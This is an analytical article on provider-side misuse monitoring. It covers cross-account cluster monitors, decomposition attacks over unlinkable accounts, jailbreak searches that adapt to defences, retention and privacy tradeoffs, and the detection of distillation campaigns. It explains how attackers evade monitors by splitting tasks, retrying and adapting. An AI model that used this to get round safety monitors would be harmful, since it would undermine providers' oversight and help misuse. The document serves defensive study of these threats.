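Li and colleagues left text to future work, although their fingerprint method came from programs that detect plagiarism and spam in text. Plagiarism and spam tend to contain copied passages, but someone looking for a jailbreak doesn't have to copy anything. A request for dangerous help only has to keep its meaning, so the attacker can reword it freely or write it in another language. An altered picture, by contrast, must stay close to the original or people will notice the change, and this keeps the attacker's queries close together.

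Harmless text requests are often almost identical. A company's program may put the same 2,000 words of instructions before every customer's question, and 30 students may paste in the same homework problem. On a stateless API, even one harmless conversation looks repetitive, because each request contains the whole transcript so far. If each of 20 turns adds 100 words, the last request shares 95% of its text with the one before. Harmless queries are therefore close together while the attacker's can be far apart, which is the worst case for the defender in Hooda and colleagues' formula.

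A provider can remove some false matches by comparing only the new text in each request, leaving out fixed instructions and earlier turns. This doesn't prevent false matches from the students, or from someone who regenerates a poor answer five times. It also misses reworded requests, so the provider needs a monitor that compares meaning, preferably across accounts.

Some attacks on language models resemble the image attacks. For example, the Best-of-N method sends many versions of the same request, and a program that ignores small random changes could easily group them. Similarity alone would be weak evidence, because the students' requests would form a group too. But if a classifier has also given many of the requests in a group high risk scores, even scores just below its threshold for blocking, the provider has a good reason to look at the account.

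## Monitor all accounts together

An account monitor can't connect requests from different accounts, even if one person controls them all. For example, *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes a monitor that lists which components of a harmful tool each user has obtained, but assumes that attackers don't split their work across accounts. To catch attackers who split their work this way, a provider has to compare requests from all its customers.

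In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) first measured how much an ordinary monitor misses when it reads one agent's transcript at a time. They built a system in which one model plans a hacking task and gives small parts of it to other agents under separate accounts. The planning model solved none of the hard test tasks alone, but it solved 37% to 40% with help from stronger agents that never saw the whole task. The monitor caught these attacks about a fifth as often as attacks that kept all the steps in one conversation.

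### How the cluster monitor works

Brown and colleagues then built a monitor that groups related requests from all accounts. It handles each new request in five steps:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the request, along with the conversation so far, and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, even if they share few words.
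3. The monitor compares these numbers with the centre of each existing cluster, which is roughly the average of the texts already in it. If the nearest centre is close enough, the request joins that cluster and shifts its centre slightly. If not, the request starts a new cluster.
4. The monitor stores suspicious requests with their cluster, and leaves out exact duplicates.
5. A second model steps in if the request looks suspicious, though not enough to refuse outright, or if the cluster has built up enough suspicion. This model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones, and decides whether to refuse it.

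The monitor treats a cluster as suspicious enough if its k highest scores add up to at least a set threshold and at least k earlier requests scored above a minimum. Suppose the ordinary monitor refuses requests that score 0.9 or higher, and a cluster needs three scores of at least 0.4 that add up to at least 1.5. Five accounts send related requests that score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.55. The ordinary monitor wouldn't refuse any of them, but the top three scores add up to 1.65, so the second model reads the requests together.

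Because the monitor uses the highest scores rather than the average, harmless requests in the same cluster don't dilute the evidence. But a large cluster can reach the threshold by chance. If 1% of harmless requests score above 0.5, a cluster of 1,000 harmless requests will contain about ten such scores, more than enough to trigger the second model.

The second model's instructions partly correct for this. They tell it to give more weight to offensive steps that recur in several sessions than to repetition within one session. They also tell it not to refuse a request merely because it mentions vulnerabilities or security competitions, and to treat everything it reads as untrusted data, because the requests may contain text meant to influence its verdict.

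### Why the monitor doesn't recluster everything

A provider could instead sort all its stored conversations into new clusters at regular intervals. This works for research on how people use a model, but not for a monitor that has to classify a query before the user gets an answer.

Suppose the provider has stored a million conversations, each represented by 1,000 numbers, and receives a new request. Reclustering by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons of 1,000 multiplications each, or 500 trillion multiplications. Comparing the new request with every stored conversation takes a billion multiplications. If the provider has already grouped the conversations into 5,000 clusters, comparing the request with the cluster centres takes five million.

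In general, with N stored conversations, M clusters and d numbers per embedding, the work grows as

full reclustering: d × N²

comparison with every conversation: d × N

comparison with cluster centres: d × M

The monitor also has to sort the clusters by similarity, which adds a little computation. In Brown and colleagues' tests, the monitor's total computation followed the last of these formulas, and its storage grew in proportion to the number of clusters. The second model uses far more computing power than the comparison, so the monitor stays fast only if it rarely calls that model. About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay.

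### What the monitor caught

The attacks in the main test were exercises from hacking competitions, which the monitors were instructed to refuse. Brown and colleagues hid them among harmless records of coding agents and web assistants, with either ten or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. At the higher ratio, for example, they mixed 272 harmful conversations with 27,200 harmless ones. They ran 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with new harmless traffic. The ordinary monitor and the cluster monitor used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the comparison is fair, although a newer model might improve both.

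A campaign here means all the conversations that serve one attack. It counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one harmful request. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused at least one request.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
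| 10 | Cluster | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cluster | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100, looser settings | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100, looser settings | Cluster | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The cluster monitor's advantage is clearest in the last two rows, where it caught as many campaigns as the ordinary monitor with fewer than half as many wrongful refusals. It also caught campaigns about 30% earlier, which matters because the first steps of an attack usually gather information and the last ones do the damage. But catching a campaign may not stop it, because the attacker can continue after a refused request unless the provider also acts against the accounts.

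Brown and colleagues found that the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows very large. A real service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. The harmless traffic in the test was also mostly ordinary coding and web tasks, so a service with many professional security testers should expect more false positives.

Six people then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They could see its scores and cluster assignments, and made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. They found that parts of one attack could end up in neighbouring clusters, and that old, ambiguous requests could cause false alarms long afterwards. In response, Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to analyse several related clusters at once and pass only the most suspicious requests to the second model.

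In the exercise, the monitor could also catch ordinary jailbreaks, which it wasn't designed to detect. The attackers reused variations of the same prompt even when they switched accounts, and the monitor flagged them more often as related requests built up in other sessions. Adding more history from a single conversation stopped helping after the first few thousand tokens.

### Most flags will be wrong

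A false positive rate of 1.47% sounds low, but a service with a million harmless conversations would have 14,700 wrongful refusals. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many real attacks there are. The share of flags that are right is

real attacks caught / (real attacks caught + harmless conversations flagged)

Suppose there are ten campaigns among the million harmless conversations. With a detection rate of 65.8%, the cluster monitor would catch six or seven of them, with about 2,200 wrongful refusals for each campaign caught. The ordinary monitor would catch about one fewer, five or six, with the same total number of wrongful refusals. Almost all of the cluster monitor's flags would therefore still be wrong.

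This is the base-rate problem. When attacks are rare, even a small error rate on harmless traffic produces far more false flags than true ones. The test understated the problem because it included 272 harmful conversations alongside 27,200 harmless ones, so a 1.47% error rate on the harmless ones means only 400 wrongful refusals. If there were ten campaigns per million conversations, the monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.0007% for half its flags to be correct.

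Regular users would also notice the errors. If each conversation had an independent 1.47% chance of a wrongful refusal, someone with 20 conversations a week would have a 26% chance of at least one. In practice, the refusals would be concentrated among some users, so most would have none.

Another monitor, *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), links requests by their content and ignores account data. One part learns to group the pieces of a harmful plan, even if they look unrelated, and another checks that the first hasn't grouped harmless people who share an interest. TwinGate detected more than 76% of harmful plans, with a false positive rate below 0.2% per request. If errors were independent, a harmless conversation with ten requests would have up to a 2% chance of a false flag, which is no better than the cluster monitor's 1.47%.

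The provider can't have people review every flag either. At ten minutes each, 14,700 flags would take 2,450 hours, or a full day's work for about 300 people. If a further automatic check cleared 99% of the wrongful flags and kept 90% of the real ones, about 147 wrongful flags and six real ones would remain, which three people could review in a day. But the new check has to use different evidence, such as the customer's payment history or approved line of work, because a third model that reads the same text would probably repeat many of the second model's mistakes.

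Until that check is complete, the provider should only delay flagged requests, because bans would mostly hit honest customers.

### Searches for a jailbreak

Cluster monitors look most promising against attackers who search for a jailbreak by trial and error, because they send many related requests. In November, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues tested this with two known attacks (*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, 2026). One was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated method that AISI used with about 660,000 queries. The other, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, uses a language model to rewrite a prompt after each failed attempt.

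Boundary Point Jailbreaking succeeded 77% of the time and the other attack 80% against classifiers that evaluate one query at a time. Their success rates fell to 0% and 9% against classifiers that evaluate groups of similar queries. However, attackers who adapted to the group classifiers reached success rates of up to 100%.

The low rates therefore apply to attackers who use existing tools unchanged. Many attackers will do this, so the protection is still useful, but a provider can't assume it will last once attackers know about the cluster monitor. The provider should test the monitor against people who know how it works, and keep the classifiers and account limits that would still apply if it failed.

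### The same traffic from one actor or several strangers

Better clustering could improve these results, but no analysis of requests can reliably identify an attack in which the attacker splits a harmful task into parts that are each acceptable, requests them from accounts the provider can't link, and combines the answers on their own computer. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study this kind of attack in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*.

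Suppose three accounts each ask for a different part of a harmful program. They might all belong to one attacker, or to three programmers who have never met and who each need one part for honest work. The text and timing of the requests and the account details could be identical in both cases.

A monitor that sees only this traffic has to treat the two cases alike. If it allows all three requests, the attacker gets the whole program, but if it blocks one, it may block an honest programmer. A more capable model doesn't solve this, because everything it can calculate from the traffic, including embeddings, risk scores and draft answers, is also the same in both cases. The two cases differ in where the answers go afterwards, which the provider can't see.

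Sun and colleagues also calculated how many harmless requests a monitor has to block to stop such an attack. The attacker needs every part, so blocking one part is enough. The provider does the least harm by choosing the part that the fewest harmless people request. Let d be the number of harmless requests for that part. If nothing distinguishes the attacker's request from the others, the monitor has to block all of them to be sure of stopping the attack. If the provider is willing to block only B harmless requests on average, the best it can do is block that part with probability B/d, so

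lowest possible attack success = 1 − B/d

or zero if B is at least d. Suppose 10, 20 and 50 harmless people request the three parts, 80 in total. Blocking the first part for everyone stops the attack, but blocks 10 of the 80 harmless requests, or 12.5%. If the provider accepts a rate of only 1%, B is 0.8 and the attack succeeds at least 92% of the time.

The provider can stop attacks while blocking fewer harmless requests if those requests come from familiar accounts. An attacker who uses new accounts then stands out, and the provider can block the part only for newcomers. In Sun and colleagues' collection of 91 test tasks, stopping every attack meant blocking 17.54% of the harmless requests for the same parts when every harmless user also had a new account, but only about 0.80% when these users kept recognisable accounts.

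### Retries remove the advantage

Familiar accounts help the monitor much less if users can try again. To stop an attacker who makes 16 attempts at the same part, the monitor has to block all 16, and it will also block some honest newcomers up to 16 times. If the provider can block only 1% of these harmless requests, the monitor has to let more attackers through. With familiar accounts, the lowest possible attack success rate rises from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with 16.

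This increase is large because each blocked retry counts as another mistake. If the provider instead counts only the people who never get an answer, someone it blocks 16 times counts once, and Sun and colleagues' formula no longer depends on the number of attempts. Both ways of counting are reasonable. The second fits a service where a wrongful refusal mainly matters if it keeps someone from finishing their work.

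A monitor that sometimes allows a part and sometimes blocks it has a problem under either count. If each of n parts has a chance r of getting through on every attempt, and the attacker can make R attempts at each, the chance of getting them all is

(1 − (1 − r)^R)^n

If an attack has three parts and each attempt at a part has a 20% chance of success, the attacker completes all three 0.8% of the time with one attempt per part, 71% with ten and more than 99% with 30. Adjusting the request in response to earlier results helps even more. In a simulation, an attacking program that adapted using only whether each request was allowed or blocked typically reached a 99.4% success rate, compared with 47.2% for one that never changed its approach. The monitor gets no comparable feedback from its own decisions, because blocking a request doesn't reveal whether it came from an attacker or an honest user.

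The only way to prevent this is to block at least one part every time anyone requests it, which again blocks the honest people who need it.

### What the tests add to the argument

Sun and colleagues tested ten policies on their 91 harmful programming tasks, which commercial models refused as a whole but answered in parts. They also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. A policy could block at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

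No policy both stopped the attacks and stayed within these limits. The best realistic policy within the limits still let 97.64% of attacks succeed. Another policy was given a list of exactly which part each request would supply, which no real monitor has. It could stop every attack, but only by blocking 22.34% of the harmless requests for those parts. On groups of tasks the monitors hadn't seen, every policy within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed after one attempt and all of them after two.

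TwinGate, one of the ten, blocked 43% to 63% of ordinary traffic when it met only the 1% limit on similar requests, and blocked nothing when it met both limits. Its earlier results were much better, probably because the harmless traffic in those tests didn't come from people asking for the same parts as the attackers. A version of Brown and colleagues' monitor also blocked nothing, but it received only users' requests. The original also monitors agents' actions, so this result is weak evidence against it.

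These experiments confirm the mathematics, but they don't show how often the problem arises on a real service. The researchers had language models write the harmless requests, then randomly chose which of the matching requests belonged to the attacker, so a monitor could identify the attacker's requests only by luck. Real attackers may write differently from honest users, work at odd hours or ask for combinations that few other people want.

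The number of harmless requests for each part matters too. When there was only about one harmless request for each attack request, the best two policies within the limits let through 40% and 65% of attacks on the first attempt, and 84% and 100% after five attempts. A provider should therefore find out how common each part is in its own traffic. Blocking a part that almost nobody else requests does little harm, but blocking code that sends email would affect many users whose ordinary programs need it.

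The argument also shows only that both explanations are possible, not that they are equally likely. Suppose three new accounts request matching parts of an attack on the same company within an hour. They could belong to three unrelated people, but if past investigations found one person behind nine out of ten such groups, a provider that blocked such groups would be wrong about 10% of the time. The 92% in the example applies when nothing in the traffic favors either explanation.

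A search for a jailbreak is a different problem, because the attacker wants a single answer that is harmful by itself. Few honest users request that answer, so the provider can block it without harming many of them. The limit therefore doesn't explain why adapted attacks beat the cluster monitors in the November study, and better monitors might catch more of those attacks.

### Evidence from outside the requests

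A provider can get around the limit by using information from outside the requests. Sun and colleagues list several kinds, including payment details, reputation and reliable proof of identity. If the three accounts share a payment card, for example, they are much less likely to belong to three strangers. Making new accounts expensive also helps, because it limits how many identities an attacker can create and how many times they can retry.

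A privacy-preserving credential could use cryptography to prove that its holder has only one account without revealing who they are. The provider would still depend on the issuer to check that nobody gets two credentials.

Vetting users also gives a provider evidence beyond the requests themselves, as long as only the people it checked use the approval. For managed workspaces, OpenAI limits its cybersecurity approvals to internal users and workflows, and customers can't extend them to their own clients.

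If the model is an agent, the provider may also be able to see what it does with the answers. Three pieces of code could have many uses, but if three agents run them against the same server, their users are unlikely to be unrelated. The provider can also make agents work in a sandbox, a closed environment from which they can't reach other computers. This doesn't help if the attacker copies the code and runs it elsewhere.

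Sometimes a provider finds the evidence only after an attack. Brown and colleagues describe a campaign against 30 targets in which attackers gave Anthropic's coding agent small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic later identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions, too late to prevent the first steps. Such an investigation can still link accounts that seemed unrelated and help the provider watch for the same people in future, but only if the provider has kept the old sessions.

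### What a longer record costs in privacy

Anthropic's 30-day record of conversations with its most capable models mainly affects business customers who previously had zero data retention, because Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists Best-of-N jailbreaking, espionage and data extortion as examples of attacks that show up only across many requests. OpenAI's example, in Axios, is someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another.

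A record this long covers most automated searches, which may finish within hours. It works less well against an attacker who spreads requests over a longer period, because the provider can't compare new requests with ones it has deleted. Keeping everything for a year would help, but a break-in would then expose 12 times as much customer data.

By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log that they can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic may also keep flagged conversations for longer than 30 days. False positives therefore reduce people's privacy as well as their access to the model. If reviewers could open every conversation flagged by a monitor with a 1.47% false positive rate, they could open 14,700 of every million harmless conversations.

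Governments can also demand data that a provider has kept, though the provider can't hand over what it has already deleted. A US agency can ask Anthropic to preserve a user's data for 90 days, three times the normal period, while the agency seeks an order to obtain it. National security orders can require the content itself. In 2024, Anthropic received between 0 and 99 national security letters, orders and directives, the narrowest range it reports, so such demands have been rare.

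The rule could also drive customers away. In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic expected it to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", and saw a real risk to its business if competitors didn't adopt a similar rule.

As a compromise, both companies are introducing monitoring that leaves the content under the customer's control. Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, scans a rolling window of conversations for signs of serious misuse or stolen login details. It sends its flags to the customer's staff, so nobody at Anthropic has to read them. Customers pay their cloud company for the storage. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, sends OpenAI only the category and severity of a suspected problem. The customer sees the full alert and can choose to share the content, for example in an appeal.

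This arrangement works well when the whole pattern lies within one company's traffic, as it might if an employee or someone with a stolen key misused the model. It is probably weaker against an attacker who uses accounts at several companies. A monitor can't group requests by meaning from their category and severity alone. It needs their embeddings or something similar, which would reveal much of what the requests were about if they left the customer's storage. The provider could avoid this by comparing only requests that already look suspicious, but it would then miss plans whose parts all look harmless.

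Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero data retention for internal work until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready for them. Its live classifiers still check these customers' requests, but it has no stored conversations to compare. OpenAI can withdraw a customer's zero retention for particular models, after notifying the customer in writing, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then store the content that its classifiers flag and have people review it.

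A provider can also store less data. The cluster monitor needs the centre of every cluster but the full text of only the most suspicious requests, so the provider could delete most harmless conversations within days. But it could not search them later if an investigation turned up a pattern that nobody had been looking for.

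## Detect campaigns that copy a model's behaviour

A cluster monitor starts from requests that look at least slightly harmful. Someone copying a model's behaviour through distillation may never send one, because they can do it with ordinary questions about programming, mathematics or data analysis.

A search for a jailbreak can end with one success, but a copied model improves gradually as its training data grows. If the provider blocks one answer in ten, the copier loses only about a tenth of the data. An honest customer could have sent any one of the questions, so the provider can detect a campaign only by examining traffic in aggregate and finding many accounts that ask for the same kind of answer.

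Developers also distill models with permission. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives two examples in its *Issue Brief* (2026): making a smaller version of a flagship model and adapting a model to the life sciences. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* uses the term "adversarial distillation" only for systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs to train or improve another. A classifier can't tell from a request whether the developer has permission.

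### What Anthropic reported in February

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell access from large pools of accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
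|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

DeepSeek accounts for only about 1% of the exchanges, but their number is a rough guide to their value. Some of its prompts asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training rewards the better ones, so a grade of a few characters can be as useful to the copier as a page of text.

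Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions but did not publish the records behind them. None of the accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Google and OpenAI made similar complaints that month. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google reported one campaign of over 100,000 requests against Gemini, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a memo to Congress.

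### About 670 exchanges per account

The 16 million exchanges average about 670 for each of the 24,000 accounts. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, but over 30 days this would be 22 exchanges a day per account, fewer than many honest customers send. A customer on Anthropic's lowest standard tier could make 1,000 requests a minute, enough to send all 670 in 40 seconds.

A per-account limit would therefore have to be extremely low to matter. If all 24,000 accounts worked every day, the time needed to collect 16 million exchanges would be:

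| Daily limit per account | Days needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 67 |

A limit of ten exchanges a day would make the service nearly useless for most customers, and the copier could still finish in about two months or buy more accounts. Counting flags would not help either, since most accounts with 670 harmless exchanges would never receive one.

The average varied by company. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, while the other two companies' accounts averaged about 570. A moderate per-account limit might have slowed Moonshot without affecting the other two.

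A later campaign against OpenAI sent far fewer requests per user. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. That averages two prompts per user per day, which no usable rate limit would stop.

### What links the accounts

Anthropic's example of the repeated prompts it saw tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its findings with complete and transparent reasoning. One such prompt is harmless, but Anthropic describes variations arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill.

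DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent traffic in identical, synchronized patterns. Anthropic took this as a sign of load balancing, in which software spreads work over many accounts so that none is overloaded or stands out.

Anthropic also used request metadata, the information that accompanies a request, to trace some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and to match Moonshot's campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. It did not say which details it used, presumably because future copiers would then change them. A provider can close a campaign's accounts without knowing who is behind them, as long as it knows that the accounts belong together and break its rules.

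Each of these signals also occurs among honest customers, so the provider has to combine them. The standard way is to multiply odds:

odds after a signal = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the signal is among pairs of accounts with the same operator than among unrelated pairs. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Evidence added | Likelihood ratio | Odds that two accounts share an operator |
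|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 to 100,000 |
| Same prompt template | 100 | 1 to 1,000 |
| Same hours of activity | 20 | 1 to 50 |
| Same payment card | 1,000 | 20 to 1 |

A provider that linked accounts by template alone would be wrong about 999 times in 1,000, because many customers use the same software. With all three signals, it would be right about 95% of the time. Multiplying the evidence from the three signals overstates its strength if they tend to occur together for innocent reasons. A single operator behind many accounts may also be honest. For example, a company that runs one program from 50 accounts on a corporate card would show all three signals.

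Proxy services make distillation campaigns harder to detect and stop. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. The mixing makes the distillation pattern in each account harder to see, and closing an account also cuts off people who only wanted to use Claude.

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) suggested other signals in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They advised providers to look for subscriptions with unusually heavy use and new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. These checks suit another practice the agencies describe, in which teams of developers share premium subscriptions bought in bulk, but they would not catch an account that sends 22 requests a day.

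### Four kinds of countermeasure

Providers have tried or considered four kinds of measure against campaigns:

| Measure | What the copier loses | Cost to honest customers | How the copier can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the model's reasoning | The most valuable training text | Less insight into what an agent is doing | Train on answers and summaries |
| Closing account networks | Future access, but not data already collected | Wrongful closures | Open new accounts |
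| Sharing indicators with other providers | The chance to start afresh elsewhere | Some privacy | Change addresses, cards and templates |
| Degrading answers | Quality of the data | Worse answers for anyone wrongly suspected | Test and filter the answers |

Most of the published measurements concern reasoning.

### Hide the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning at length before answering. OpenAI shows users only a summary of this reasoning, because the full text would help a competitor train a model.

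For *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, OpenAI measured how much more a student model learns from another model's full reasoning than from summaries of it. According to *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, OpenAI recorded an Astra-class model doing programming and defensive security work. It trained one copy of a student model on the summaries and another on the full reasoning, then gave both a little reinforcement learning. The results below are from two tests of cybersecurity skill, using the largest thinking-token budget.

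| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The student with the full reasoning had higher final scores, but the student with only summaries still reached 73% and 80% of them. With a small allowance of about 16,000 tokens, the student with only summaries scored higher on ExploitBench, 18.0% compared with 13.6%.

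Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, they argue that most tests of such defenses stop too early, because a real copier would continue with reinforcement learning. In their experiments, data that is easy to get from current APIs improved a model's reasoning as much as the full hidden text that attacks extract. OpenAI's results on SEC-bench Pro partly support their argument, since reinforcement learning cut the advantage of full reasoning from ninefold to about 1.3-fold. On ExploitBench, however, the gap in points grew. OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning, and more of it might have changed both results.

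Copiers evidently value the models' hidden reasoning. The July campaign got OpenAI's models to reproduce protected reasoning in visible form, without breaking the encryption or entering any database. OpenAI first saw low-level activity on July 1. By July 28, when it reports having stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. The 16,000 prompts at the peak were attempts, and OpenAI did not say how many worked, so the amount of reasoning copied is unknown.

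OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution. He asked Moonshot for comment, but the article contains no reply.

### From 54.0% to 0.2%

OpenAI has since trained its models to recognise and refuse attempts to extract reasoning. Classifiers check requests and outputs, including anything the model sends to outside tools. GPT-6.2 also ties hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. Customers can still edit an earlier turn, but the API then discards the reasoning that followed it.

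To test these defenses, OpenAI used six attacking models that could see only what an outsider sees and adapt to the responses. Their average success rate at extracting reasoning from earlier questions was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original defenses and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The model and the defenses both changed, so the test does not show how much each contributed to the drop.

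A sensible copier would choose whichever attack works better. If both kinds of reasoning are equally useful, the best available success rate fell from 54.0% to 0.9%, which is a 60-fold drop, compared with the 270-fold drop in the headline figures.

This improvement hinders a copier more than an attacker who needs a single success. At a 0.9% success rate per attempt, an attacker who wants one piece of hidden reasoning would need 111 attempts on average. A copier who wants 100,000 pieces would need about 11 million attempts, compared with 185,000 before. With one query per attempt and 670 queries per account, the copier would need about 16,600 accounts instead of 276. But people who spent weeks on the problem might do better than OpenAI's attacking models, and a copier who found a reliable method could use it on every account.

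In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that the company's new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The amount remaining could therefore be anywhere from a tenth to a hundredth of the original. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the figure measures how many reasoning tokens distillers extracted. It does not cover ordinary answers, which are also very useful for training a copy. 日本時事新聞 adds that the figure is for Anthropic's own platform, while some of the accounts in the February campaigns used Claude through other companies' clouds.

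Anthropic can also count only the distillers it recognises. Suppose distillers were taking 100 units of data, and Anthropic knew about 90. If it cut those 90 by 95%, 4.5 would remain, plus the 10 it did not know about. The true reduction would be 85.5%, or less if some distillers had switched to methods Anthropic had not noticed.

These defences can also affect honest customers. Anthropic's new classifiers wrongly stop fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, which could be up to 10,000 a day on a service that receives ten million a day. OpenAI did not publish an error rate. Its customers may pay more and wait longer if their programs shorten or correct earlier turns in a conversation, because the model then has to redo its reasoning.

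O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to trace what an agent did. In his view, the reasoning often gives the first sign that an agent has gone wrong, so hiding it can let a bad process run longer. A provider could reduce this problem by monitoring the full reasoning and warning the customer, but the customer would then have to rely on the provider's judgement.

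### Close whole networks

OpenAI looks for links between accounts and closes linked accounts together. It reports closing thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, with a large increase over the summer. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 says the aim is to leave copiers with less data, higher costs and slower progress (*大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战*, 2026).

The number of closures doesn't show whether this is working, because more closures could mean better detection or simply more fraudulent accounts. A network like the one Anthropic found could lose all 20,000 accounts in one week and replace them the next. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, writes that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. OpenAI would also need to report how many exchanges each account completed before closure and how many closures were mistakes.

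Detecting copying quickly matters because the copier keeps everything collected before an account is closed. If phone checks at $0.26 each were the only cost, 24,000 accounts would cost $6,240. If every account were closed after 67 exchanges instead of 670, the copier would need 240,000 accounts, costing $62,400, to collect the same number of exchanges. That would still be cheap for an AI company, but opening ten times as many accounts would leave more traces.

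Providers can also make the accounts harder to get. Anthropic has tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says fraudsters exploited most. Since November 20, OpenAI's usage policies have required approval for any service that connects other people directly to its models. This puts the proxy services outside the rules, but a company that only builds OpenAI's models into its own app does not need approval.

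### Share what other providers can use

An indicator is a technical detail, such as a network address, that helps another company recognise the same actor. Anthropic shares indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities, some of which had seen the same actors on their own platforms. After the July campaign, OpenAI passed information to the Frontier Model Forum because other companies' models had the same vulnerability.

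The NSA, CISA and the FBI want this sharing to extend to services that resell several companies' models. They report that Chinese companies deliberately divide their requests among providers and switch automatically when one blocks them. Sharing may reveal a large campaign that looks small to each provider. Nobody has published how many accounts or exchanges companies have stopped by using shared indicators, and the model companies are competitors with reasons not to share customer data.

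Events in December suggest that when some developers crack down, copiers can still move to another developer's models. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that Chinese developers were rushing to extract capabilities from Google's latest models. *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had noticed a surge of unusual demand for Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon. Google DeepMind was banning suspicious accounts and preparing other measures.

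This account is provisional. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026) attributes the information about Google's response to two people familiar with internal discussions. Google had not commented, and the report did not name the Chinese companies. If the report is right, some of the harvesting that Anthropic prevented has moved to Google. Preventing it still helps Anthropic as a business, but does little to stop the spread of models without safeguards, which is Anthropic's stated reason for concern.

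### Give suspected copiers worse answers

The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected copiers, to make the data less useful.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way of choosing a model's tokens so that its reasoning still leads to good answers but is bad training material. In one comparison, reported in a talk on the method, the original model still solved 80% of the problems, while the accuracy of a student model trained on its reasoning fell from 62% to about 45%. Most of the text looked normal, with a few odd passages, such as computer codes in the middle of a sum about pupils' money. The speaker expected that a copier could get around the method by filtering the text.

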